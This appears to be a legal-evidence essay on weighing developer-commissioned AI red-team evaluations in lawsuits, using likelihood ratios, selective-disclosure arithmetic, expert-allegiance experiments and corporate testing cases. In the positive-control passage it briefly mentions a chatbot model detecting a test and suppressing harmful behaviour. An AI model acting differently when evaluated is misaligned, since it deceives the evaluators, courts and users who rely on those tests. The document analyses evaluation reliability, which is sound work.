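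Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* notes that facts about a person are irrelevant to an argument the person makes but can be relevant to the person's testimony. A red-team report contains both argument and testimony. Anyone can check the argument that 520 clean replies support a certain harm rate, but the statement that the firm ran these 520 prompts and no others is testimony.

That testimony can matter a great deal. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, but nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter had decided in advance to report those three flips, however they landed, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have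 been tails, and the probability falls to 6%.

Examining the three reported flips more closely would not reveal which rule the reporter followed, and a jury studying 520 clean replies could not tell from them how the testers chose what to report. If the court knows about every test and how the testers made that choice, the objection succeeds, and knowing who paid should add almost nothing. Until the court knows this, the origin of the evaluation is a reasonable guide to the missing facts.

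### Research that began before the lawsuit

Boden and Ozonoff saw little point in separating litigation research from other research. Patterson goes further in *Conflicts of interest in scientific expert testimony*, suggesting that judges deciding admissibility should perhaps be more careful with research done before the lawsuit than with research done for it. He thinks jurors can recognise the bias of a witness hired for trial, because it resembles that of any other interested witness, but that bias in earlier research may lie in subtle design choices that they would miss.

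Patterson overstates the problem when he suggests that courts would admit such research without further scrutiny. In *Metabolife*, Hawkins counted the Columbia study as independent of the litigation and still wanted the trial judge to examine its methods. Patterson's argument does support extending the discount to some pre-launch tests, but not dropping it for defence evaluations.

Jurors can recognise that a hired tester wants to please the client, but this also helps less than it seems to, because they can't see how many other testers the client tried. Some may therefore ignore a sound test, while others may trust a result the client picked as the most favourable of ten.

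### How much an honest clean result proves

Before discounting a clean result, it helps to know how strong the evidence would be if nobody had interfered with it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

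Suppose an unsafe system gives a harmful reply to a fraction p_u of the test prompts, and a safe one to a smaller fraction p_s. The unsafe system gets through one prompt without harm with probability 1 − p_u, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p_u)^n. Dividing by the same expression for the safe system gives:

**Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n**

The hypothetical firm uses 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, a result with no failures has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, unsafe to safe. A juror who started at even odds should then put the probability that the system is unsafe at about 7%.

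If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. At a rate of 0.1%, the unsafe system would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. An honest test can therefore show much about common harms but very little about rare ones. To cut the odds tenfold, testers would need 458 prompts at the higher pair of rates and 4,602 at the lower pair.

Kaur also calculates how high the harm rate could plausibly be after a clean result. After 520 harmless replies, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%. A million similar prompts could still produce up to about 5,700 harmful replies.

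These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but testers often write many variations on a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a group, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. This rough adjustment raises the ratio from 0.07 to about 0.46.

The prompts must also resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks, but it is relevant to the 520-prompt example because the family is suing over ordinary use.

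None of these weaknesses depends on who ran the test, so a court that has already allowed for a small sample shouldn't also treat that as a sign of bias.

### The best of several campaigns

Red teamers adapt their prompts as they go, so counting prompts overstates how much they have tested. In Kaur's terms, a whole campaign is one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign finds harm in an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it finds harm in a safe one. A single campaign that finds no harm has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). With Kaur's values of q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, which are illustrations and not estimates, the ratio is about 0.11.

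Kaur's formula for repeated campaigns assumes that the jury hears about all of them. The extension to hidden campaigns is this reference's own derivation. Suppose a developer runs m independent campaigns and shows a clean one whenever it has one. It has nothing to show only if every campaign finds harm, which happens with probability q1^m if the system is unsafe and q0^m if it is safe. The jury therefore sees a clean result in all other cases, and:

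**Likelihood ratio = (1 − q1^m) / (1 − q0^m)**

Gelbach's figures for contaminated soil are the numerator of this fraction, with q1 = 0.75. In the table, q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.1, and the juror starts at even odds.

| Campaigns run | Chance of a clean one if unsafe | Chance of a clean one if safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
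| 3 | 27% | 99.9% | 0.27 | 21% |
| 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 0.65 | 39% |

The same figures apply if the developer stops at its first clean result, where m is the largest number of campaigns it was prepared to run. As m grows without limit, the ratio approaches 1 and the clean result loses its value as evidence.

The earlier example, in which two of the three firms found harm, shows how much the hidden results matter. A juror who hears only about the clean campaign, and assumes it was the only one, puts the probability that the system is unsafe at 10%. If the juror knows that the lawyers would have shown the best of three, the probability rises to 21%. If the juror sees all three results, it is 90%, because with these values one harmful result cancels the clean one and the other raises the odds ninefold.

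Hiding results can also hurt a developer. If it ran five campaigns and all were clean, disclosing all five would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.00002, where a lower ratio favours the developer. If it showed only one and the jury suspected that it was the best of five, the ratio would be 0.41.

The discount can decide whether the jury finds the system unsafe. Suppose a juror believes, based on the other evidence, that the system is 80% likely to be unsafe. A clean result from a single campaign lowers that to 31%, below the 50% civil threshold, but a clean result chosen as the best of five campaigns lowers it only to 62%.

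The jury may never learn how many campaigns there were. Courts disagree about whether shopping for experts is an exceptional circumstance that lets the other side question the ones who won't testify. Gelbach cites a 1990 Louisiana decision that held it was and a later Alabama decision that rejected that view. A juror who doesn't know how many campaigns there were should average over the possibilities. If one campaign and five are equally likely, the ratio is 0.27, the same as for the best of three campaigns.

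Two things would make the discount smaller. Firms that use similar prompts and scoring will tend to get similar results, so hiring several of them gives the developer fewer chances of a lucky result. If their results always matched, the ratio would stay at 0.11 however many firms the lawyers hired. Lawyers may also hire a second expert for innocent reasons. Gelbach mentions a first expert who writes a poor report or explains things badly aloud.

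Evidence from plaintiffs who show only their worst result should be discounted too. With the same values, one campaign with a harmful result raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 90%. If the family's lawyers ran five campaigns and would have shown any harmful result, the probability rises only to 71%.

### One weak campaign

A developer doesn't need to hide anything if its testers are unlikely to find harm. Suppose a campaign finds harm in an unsafe system only 20% of the time, and in a safe one 5% of the time. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.95, or 0.84. From even odds, the probability that the system is unsafe falls only to 46%. Even with full disclosure, this clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the best result from ten strong campaigns. The developer would need thirteen independent weak campaigns, all clean and all disclosed, to match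 one clean strong campaign.

This puts numbers on Robertson's warning about picking the right expert at the first attempt. The family could win an order to disclose every test the developer ran and find nothing missing, because the developer ran only one campaign and it was weak. Asking how many campaigns there were is useful, but the answer wouldn't reveal that weakness.

Testers can't answer this criticism just by showing that they usually find harm in unsafe systems. If they find harm in 90% of unsafe systems but also in 85% of safe ones, then 10% of unsafe systems and 15% of safe ones get a clean result. That is a ratio of 0.67, so the method barely distinguishes the two.

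Kaur suggests measuring q1 with a positive control, a model already known to have the harmful ability. If the testers can't elicit the ability from that model, their failure to elicit it from the developer's model is little evidence of safety. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report their testers' success rate with them. A clean result would be weaker still if the developer's model detects a test and suppresses the harmful behaviour. Measuring q0 is harder, because someone must first establish that a comparison model is acceptably safe.

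No single percentage discount therefore fits every defence evaluation. Excluding an evaluation amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. That is close to right for a weak campaign, or for the best of a great many campaigns, but it discards good evidence if the developer ran one strong campaign and can prove it. If nobody has measured q1, the court has no basis for assuming it is as high as 0.9.

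### Harmful findings from the developer's own tests

The argument for a discount doesn't apply when the developer's own evaluation finds harm, because the developer had no reason to steer testers towards that result and a strong reason to conceal it.

A harmful finding that a developer releases is not weaker evidence because the developer suppressed others. Suppose a developer releases only one harmful finding in twenty, whether its system is safe or not. The likelihood ratio is (0.05 × q1)/(0.05 × q0). The 0.05 cancels, leaving q1/q0, which is 9 for the strong campaign. Even the weak campaign gives a ratio of 4, which raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 80%. A clean result from the same testers lowered it by only four points.

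Whether a harmful reply is evidence that a system is unsafe depends on the rates being compared. If an unsafe system gives harmful replies 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, then over 520 prompts the unsafe system should give about five and the safe one two or three. A single harmful reply therefore favours the safer rate, though Kaur calculates that a clean result is 1.4 times as much evidence for it. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful reply favours the unsafe rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54.

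The same reply matters much more if the dispute is about whether the chatbot can encourage self-harm at all. One harmful reply that testers can reproduce nearly proves that it can, and hundreds of harmless replies do almost nothing to rebut that.

A court should also check that the finding was against the developer's interest. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 hurts the company in a lawsuit about GPT-4o but also advertises GPT-5. A finding that a contractor or the user was at fault may help the developer more than a clean result would.

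### What a jury can infer from silence

Economists have an argument that offering no evaluation at all should count against a developer. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may withhold any of them but may not lie. He showed that a rational buyer assumes the withheld facts are unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

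The seller of an excellent product gains by proving its quality. Buyers then think less of the products whose sellers stay silent, so the seller of the best remaining product gains by speaking up too. This continues until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain. Milgrom thought such models could also describe courtroom battles. On this view, a jury should assume the worst of a developer that could easily provide evidence that its chatbot is safe but doesn't.

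The argument assumes that the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that this assumption was extreme. He suggested that a later model could leave the buyer unsure how many facts the salesman had, but he didn't develop one. That uncertainty is normal in court, because a silent developer may have bad results or none at all.

An extension of the earlier arithmetic, also derived here, shows that the inference from silence weakens quickly as the jury becomes less sure that the developer ran a campaign. Let t be the probability that the developer ran one strong campaign, which it would show if the results were clean. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − t + t·q1)/(1 − t + t·q0). If the jury knows that the developer ran the campaign, silence raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 90%. If there is a 50% chance that it did, silence raises that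 probability only to 63%, and if there is a 10% chance, to 52%.

Defendants also have ordinary reasons for silence, which make it less informative. The plaintiff has to prove the case, so a developer's lawyers may think the family's evidence is too weak to need an answer. They may also fear that offering one test will oblige them to hand over others.

A missing result is most revealing when the developer has already disclosed that the test exists. For example, a published system card may show that the company routinely runs a suite with separate sections on self-harm, psychosis and extremist content. If the company's expert presents new scores for psychosis and extremist content but not for self-harm, the jury has good reason to suspect that the self-harm score was bad.

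## Evidence from experiments and from earlier company-commissioned tests

Lawyers can show a jury a slanted sample by choosing among results, as in Gelbach's calculations, or among experts, as in Robertson's reply, even if being hired changes no expert's judgement. A tester may also start to favour the client after being hired, which would slant the evidence even without such selection. Psychologists have tested for this shift towards the client directly, but in experts who assess sex offenders rather than chatbots.

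### Forensic experts who scored the same files

In US trials over whether to confine a sex offender after prison, each side's psychologist often scores the same offender on the same checklist. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues had found that prosecution experts in real trials tended to give higher risk scores than defence experts. Their project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, explains why this didn't settle the matter: lawyers might simply have hired people who already leaned their way. The team therefore ran an experiment, which they published in 2013 as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*

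Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk instruments in return for a day of paid consulting. Three weeks later, 108 returned. A retired lawyer gave them a 15-minute talk, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. He also hinted at future work. Each expert then scored three or four offenders, for up to $400. The experts were not told that the lawyer was working with the researchers, that everyone had the same files, or that the sides had been assigned at random, and only four guessed.

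The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgement than the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending and has more mechanical scoring rules. The PCL-R is scored out of 40, and the evaluator has to judge, for instance, whether the person is "glib".

On the PCL-R, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution scored the three main cases about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defence. Across both instruments, the two groups' averages differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The team also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairings,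 the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time.

The Static-99R showed a weaker effect. An unsigned summary, RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), reports that the difference between the two sides was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. It also reports that in one case, prosecution experts' PCL-R scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34. The ranges overlapped so much that a single score would not have shown which side had hired the expert.

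The experts couldn't tell when allegiance affected their own work either. They agreed that it was a problem in their field but mostly thought it affected other people. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. A hired red teamer who is asked on the stand whether the client's interests affected the work will probably give a sincere "no", but that answer is very weak evidence that the work was unbiased.

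The experiment is good evidence that being hired by one side can change an expert's findings, because random assignment rules out the possibility that each side simply chose sympathetic experts. The pressure on the experts was also mild, since they spent only fifteen minutes with a lawyer, while a real case may involve weeks of contact. But no group worked for a neutral court, so the experiment can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

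The contrast between the instruments is the most useful result for AI testing. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply "encouraged" self-harm takes the same sort of judgement as deciding whether someone is glib, and a stricter scoring rule should leave less room for allegiance. It would not remove the problem, because a red teamer also chooses the evidence by writing the prompts, whereas Murrie's experts all received the same file. In the 520-prompt example, a second panel could rescore every reply without knowing who had paid for the test, but that would not show how the chatbot responds to prompts the firm never tried.

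### Later experiments and the choice of sides

Studies do not always find allegiance. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports a German experiment in which 159 psychologists and psychology students received a summary of a child sexual abuse case and were asked to act as experts for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyers, or for the court. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's account.

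The null result on ratings calls for some caution, because the researchers planned for 206 participants but could not find enough people who knew the field. The two earlier studies of credibility assessment that they review also conflict with each other. One produced allegiance by sending participants a letter from the side that had supposedly hired them, while the other tried the same method and did not produce it.

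Otzipka and Volbert also tested a remedy. They had half of their participants compare rival explanations in a structured table, a method borrowed from intelligence analysis, but this made no significant difference to the ratings or to the evidence chosen. So a testing firm that says its staff "considered alternative explanations" has not shown that they were impartial. The finding about emphasis suggests it would be more practical to check whether the sample conversations in a red-team report were chosen to suit the client. Such reports usually include a few, and the selection may be slanted even if the overall score is sound.

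Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in a death penalty case. Most (68%) would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. No one would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Neal expects similar self-selection in other kinds of litigation. If so, testers who think chatbots are dangerous are less likely to accept work from a developer's lawyers, and any drift towards the client's side after hiring would add to the bias this creates.

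### What company funding does to medical research

Researchers have measured the effects of sponsoring a drug trial far more often than those of directing a test for a lawsuit, though the two are not the same. The standard review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding.

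The review reports risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means the outcome was 27% more common in company-sponsored studies, so if 50 in 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
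| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not graded in the summary |

The row on harms is the closest to an AI safety evaluation, but it is the least informative because its interval is so wide. Sponsored studies might report reassuring results on harms a third less often than other studies, or almost three times as often. Anyone who cites Cochrane as proof that companies' safety studies are biased is relying on its finding about effectiveness.

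Poor technique did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual weak points of a trial, such as how it assigned patients to treatments, whether it lost track of them and whether it left out some outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect.

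That is a problem for a court, because Rule 702 directs the judge mostly to the expert's data and method. One likely source of the bias is the choice of question. A company can run a flawless trial of its drug against a weak competitor, and a developer can run a flawless test of blunt, single-question requests. Judges are better placed to catch the fault shown in the fourth row. Sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often, and requirement (d) of the rule is aimed at experts who claim more than their data support.

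The 1.27 ratio doesn't translate into a 27% discount. As with control over an AI test, the right discount depends on whether sponsorship helps bad products more than good ones, and the review can't separate the two. Suppose half of all products are bad, and independent studies favour 10% of the bad ones and 70% of the good ones. If sponsorship raises the total number of favourable results by 27% entirely by making bad products look better, the likelihood ratio of a favourable result (its probability for a bad product divided by its probability for a good one) rises from 0.14 to 0.45, so the result is much weaker evidence that a product is good. If the whole increase comes from testing good products more fairly, the ratio falls to 0.11 and the result is slightly stronger evidence. The truth is probably nearer the first case, but the 1.27 ratio alone doesn't establish that.

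The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in about 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison has a similar limit to the earlier evidence, because companies may pay the whole cost when they are most confident, which would produce the same gap without any bias. Trials whose full protocol was available favoured the sponsor about as often as the rest (90% against 84%, a difference that chance could explain). Publishing a protocol helps outsiders check a study, but there is no sign here that it made favourable results less common.

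### AI developers' results and outsiders' results

No comparable study exists for AI safety tests. Such a study would run the developer's test and an outsider's test on the same version of each of many models, then count how often the developer's result was better. There are only scattered comparisons, and the best known measures ability rather than safety. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested the public release in April 2025 and got about 10%. The two results could both be correct. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems, and that the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. Even so, a jury that heard only OpenAI's result would have had the wrong idea of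 the released model's ability.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, and GPT-4.1 more willing than it had expected to help with simulated misuse. That is some evidence that an outsider notices things the developer's published scores don't convey. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it had an interest in unfavourable results, and the two companies had relaxed some of the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. The tests also differed from those in OpenAI's system cards, so the results can't show that OpenAI's own scores were inflated.

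Without better data on AI, the size of any general discount for developers' tests is a guess based on research in medicine and forensic psychology. Disputes in which a company paid for tests that someone else later checked can at least show where such tests go wrong.

### Three investigations of Toyota's throttle

By early 2010 many Toyota owners had reported that their cars sped up on their own. Toyota had recalled vehicles for sticking pedals and for floor mats. The dispute was over whether the electronic throttle, which replaced a mechanical link between pedal and engine, could also be at fault. In a letter to Toyota, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) cited a regulator's chart from 2004, in which Camrys with electronic throttles had over 400% more "vehicle speed" complaints than Camrys with manual ones.

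Toyota relied heavily on Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and promised in a public statement that the firm's evaluation would be comprehensive, independent and open to peer review. When a House committee asked for the paperwork, it received a single contract, between Exponent and Toyota's defence lawyers. The contract was for "engineering consulting services related to class actions filed against Toyota", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s acceleration testing still inadequate, House members say*. James Lentz, who ran Toyota's US sales company, told the committee that Exponent had spent more than 11,000 hours on testing and analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota still insists no electronic throttle problems* reports that he also admitted Exponent had been working for the company's lawyers until very recently.

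The first public product of this work was an Exponent report attacking a critic, David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University who had found a way to make a Toyota accelerate without triggering an error code. At a hearing in May 2010 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Update on Toyota and NHTSA's Response*, 2012), the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said that Exponent had confirmed Gilbert's key findings but then faulted him for not estimating how likely such a failure was, which Exponent had not done either. Stupak called the report "a hit job, not solid science". A Stanford professor whom Toyota had asked to review Gilbert's experiment considered it a legitimate starting point.

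Michael Burgess, a Republican on the subcommittee, disagreed. He thought the hearing premature because Exponent had not finished and NASA was about to examine many of the same issues, which he called independent verification and "part of the scientific method". But he also complained that he had seen test results without a written plan for the testing, so Congress had to take Exponent's word for what it was doing. In another letter that June, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) objected that Toyota had submitted an altered copy of an Exponent working document and that neither company had produced the original.

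NASA studied the throttle for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. NASA's engineers examined the hardware and software for about ten months and reported in February 2011. They found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents. They also warned that the system was too complex for any reasonable amount of testing to prove it free of errors, so their failure to find a fault did not rule the system out as the cause.

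The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, reached a different conclusion. He and his team spent well over a year reading Toyota's source code in a secure room, and in October 2013 he testified in an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry crash that injured the driver and killed her passenger. He said that a memory error could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's fail-safes could miss it. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed, from what Toyota told it, that the car's main memory was protected against such errors. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

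| | Exponent | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Toyota's defence lawyers, then Toyota | NHTSA | Injured plaintiffs |
| Access | Vehicles and components | Vehicles, hardware and source code | Source code, for longer than NASA |
| Question | Is Gilbert right, and can the electronics cause acceleration? | Can the electronics cause large throttle openings? | Can this model's software lose control of the throttle? |
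| Finding | No electronic cause found by May 2010 | None found, but not ruled out | Defects that could do so |

Exponent was not independent by almost any measure, yet NASA's main finding agreed with it. A court that had excluded Exponent's tests solely because defence lawyers had ordered them would have thrown out a result that the government's own engineers later supported. The independence factor would also have counted against Barr, the plaintiff's expert, whose work was equally a product of litigation. Depth of access explains the differences among the three investigations better than who the client was. Barr had the source code and enough time to study it, and he reported defects that the regulator's investigators had missed.

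We can't tell from Toyota's case who was right, because a jury's verdict is not a scientific finding and Barr showed what the software could do without recovering the particular error from that Camry. Such an error leaves no trace after a restart. Barr also had a client to satisfy. The dispute does show that "no fault found" meant three different things, depending on how far the investigators could look. Toyota called Exponent's work comprehensive, which concealed how little outsiders could check.

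### Cruise and a report that blamed the client

Exponent also took on a very different commission for Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary. On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and Exponent to find the technical cause.

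Cruise published the results in January 2024. Exponent found that the taxi had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which is why it pulled over when it should have stayed still. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In meetings with officials, staff had tried to rely on a video of the crash instead of explaining what happened, but a poor internet connection sometimes kept the officials from seeing it properly.

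The report that Cruise commissioned through a law firm criticised the company's own leadership, so paying for a report doesn't guarantee a flattering one. That criticism deserves a good deal of trust, as findings against the interest of the party releasing them generally do. But Cruise's interests had changed by then. It could not run driverless taxis in California without the regulators' approval, its chief executive had resigned, and a frank report criticising the departed leadership was one of the few things that might help it recover. A developer defending a damages claim before a jury has much less to gain from admitting fault.

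Quinn Emanuel's report said the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had meant to mislead regulators. This was the report's most favourable conclusion for Cruise, and it has held up worst. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The investigators may have judged fairly on the evidence they had. Still, the discount should apply to that conclusion and not to the technical finding, which identified what Cruise needed to repair.

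### Georgia-Pacific's asbestos studies

Georgia-Pacific used to sell a joint compound, a paste for sealing the seams between wallboards, that contained chrysotile asbestos. In 2005, facing lawsuits from people who had fallen ill, it began funding research to help its defence. Outside experts recreated the product and tested how long its fibres last in the body and whether they cause disease, and this work led to eight published studies. Andrias (2013), in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, describes how closely the company was involved.

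A special arrangement put Georgia-Pacific's director of toxicology, Stewart Holm, under the company's in-house lawyers for the project. Holm co-authored all but two of the studies. For those two, he and the company's counsel held long online meetings to discuss the manuscripts and suggest changes. Two of the articles included false statements that Georgia-Pacific had played no part in designing the research, analysing the results or writing the paper.

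The articles whose lead author was David Bernstein said only that a grant from Georgia-Pacific had supported the research. But there were no grant proposals, and the company paid Bernstein by the hour. The articles did not mention that he had testified for another defendant in asbestos cases or had received money from the chrysotile industry's lobby group. Georgia-Pacific's later corrections still did not mention the lawyers' role.

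When the plaintiffs asked for the documents behind the studies, Georgia-Pacific claimed privilege. The New York appeals court upheld two orders against the company. The first called for a judge to review its internal communications privately and decide whether they fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. The second required the company to hand over the raw data, including microscope images and calculations. Andrias wrote that Georgia-Pacific could not use the experts' conclusions as a sword by "seeding the scientific literature" while withholding data that might undermine them. Repeating the studies, if that was possible at all, would have taken the plaintiffs a great deal of time and money.

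The ruling was narrower than people sometimes suggest. The court found enough reason to look into whether Georgia-Pacific had committed fraud, but did not find that it had. Georgia-Pacific did not have to give the plaintiffs its lawyers' or consultants' notes and opinions at that stage. The opinion is about the studies' secrecy, which does not make their conclusions wrong. The court did not decide whether those conclusions were wrong or whether a jury could hear about the studies.

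The Georgia-Pacific case is still the clearest warning about Kozinski's second route, which accepts publication and peer review in place of independence. All eight studies had been published, so a judge who checked only for publication would have accepted them. Reading the disclosures as well would have misinformed the judge about two of them. If a defence evaluation of a chatbot is later published in a journal, its draft history and the contract are better evidence of who controlled the work than the statement at the end of the paper. Sharing the data should also be easier than it was for Georgia-Pacific, since prompts and replies are only text.

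### Exxon's jury research at the Supreme Court

The bluntest discount of litigant-funded research on record is in a footnote. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Jeffrey Fisher, who later argued the case for Alaskan fishermen, says that Exxon then set out to fund research it could cite in its appeals. Some of the studies gave many mock juries the same hypothetical case and found that their awards were hard to predict.

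Lower courts had cut the award to $2.5 billion by the time *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* reached the Supreme Court in 2008. The justices cut it again, to about $507 million, partly because they too thought punitive awards unpredictable. Justice David Souter listed the mock-jury studies in footnote 17 but wrote of the research that "we decline to rely on it" because Exxon had partly funded it. Mauro (2008) reports in *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case* that two groups supporting Exxon had cited the studies without mentioning the funding.

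Souter's only stated reason for disregarding the studies was their funding. He identified no flaw in them, so in effect he gave them a likelihood ratio of 1, treating them as no evidence either way. Exxon still won most of what it wanted. Charles Lifland, one of its lawyers, thought Souter had distanced himself from the research "for appearance's sake", and pointed out that the Court had cited it favourably in 2001.

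Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, accept that scepticism about funded research has some merit, since every study involves many small decisions that could go either way. They object to using funding as the sole test, and show that the Court could not apply it consistently even within one opinion. Elsewhere in that opinion, Souter relied on a seven-author study of jury awards, four of whose authors worked for the National Center for State Courts. ExxonMobil's foundation had given the centre at least $10,000 over at least twenty years. Epstein and Clarke think it would be absurd to reject the study for that reason, but the footnote's logic might require it.

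They also object that researchers who disclose company funding risk having a judge ignore their work, while those who keep quiet may escape notice because most law journals had no rule requiring disclosure. Georgia-Pacific's articles show that the temptation to hide funding is real. If courts rejected every evaluation that a developer had paid for, developers would have less reason to disclose the payment and no reason to pay for a better test.

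Footnote 17 is weak precedent for a plaintiff suing over a chatbot. The Court was deciding which research to rely on in its own legal reasoning. Nobody had offered an expert under Rule 702, and there was no witness to question about the methods. The Court also did not address who controlled the research. Cass Sunstein, an author of several of the studies, said he had received only travel expenses for the one in the *Yale Law Journal* and had kept editorial control, though he also thought Souter was right not to rely on work that a party had partly funded. Bernstein worked for Georgia-Pacific by the hour, with a co-author who reported to its lawyers. A test based only on funding would treat the two men's research alike.

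## Evaluations run for regulators and by third-party auditors

Governments now test AI models themselves, and some outside groups do so without taking developers' money. A court that distrusted only evaluations a developer had paid for would not object to these. A favourable result from either source would help a developer more than any evaluation its lawyers could commission, and an unfavourable one would help the family suing it. How much more trust these results deserve depends on who chose what to test, what the testers could see, and who could have withheld the findings.

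### Four alternatives to a defence evaluation

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run some tests themselves. Statutes require developers to run others, and to publish the results or file them with an agency. Developers also hire outside auditors. Anyone with an account can also test a chatbot without the developer's help.

The entries below are typical ones, and a contract or a local law can change them.

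| | Government test | Results filed under a legal duty | Audit the developer pays for | Research without the developer's help | Defence evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | Agency | Legislators in outline, developer in detail | Developer and auditor, by contract | Researchers | Developer's lawyers |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Developer | Developer | Universities, grants or donors | Developer |
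| Access | What the developer grants, or what the law compels | Full | What the contract allows | What any customer gets | What counsel allows |
| Who can block publication | Agency | Nobody, where the law requires publication | Often the developer | Usually nobody | Counsel, until they name the expert |
| Penalty for a false statement | Official discipline | Fines, occasionally prosecution | Breach of contract, lost reputation | Retraction, lost reputation | Perjury, if the expert lies under oath |
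| Predates the dispute? | Usually | Usually, except incident reports | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

An expert hired for trial faces one of the harshest penalties for lying. That is only partly reassuring, because such penalties, including fines for false filings, deter people from inventing results but not from using lenient tests.

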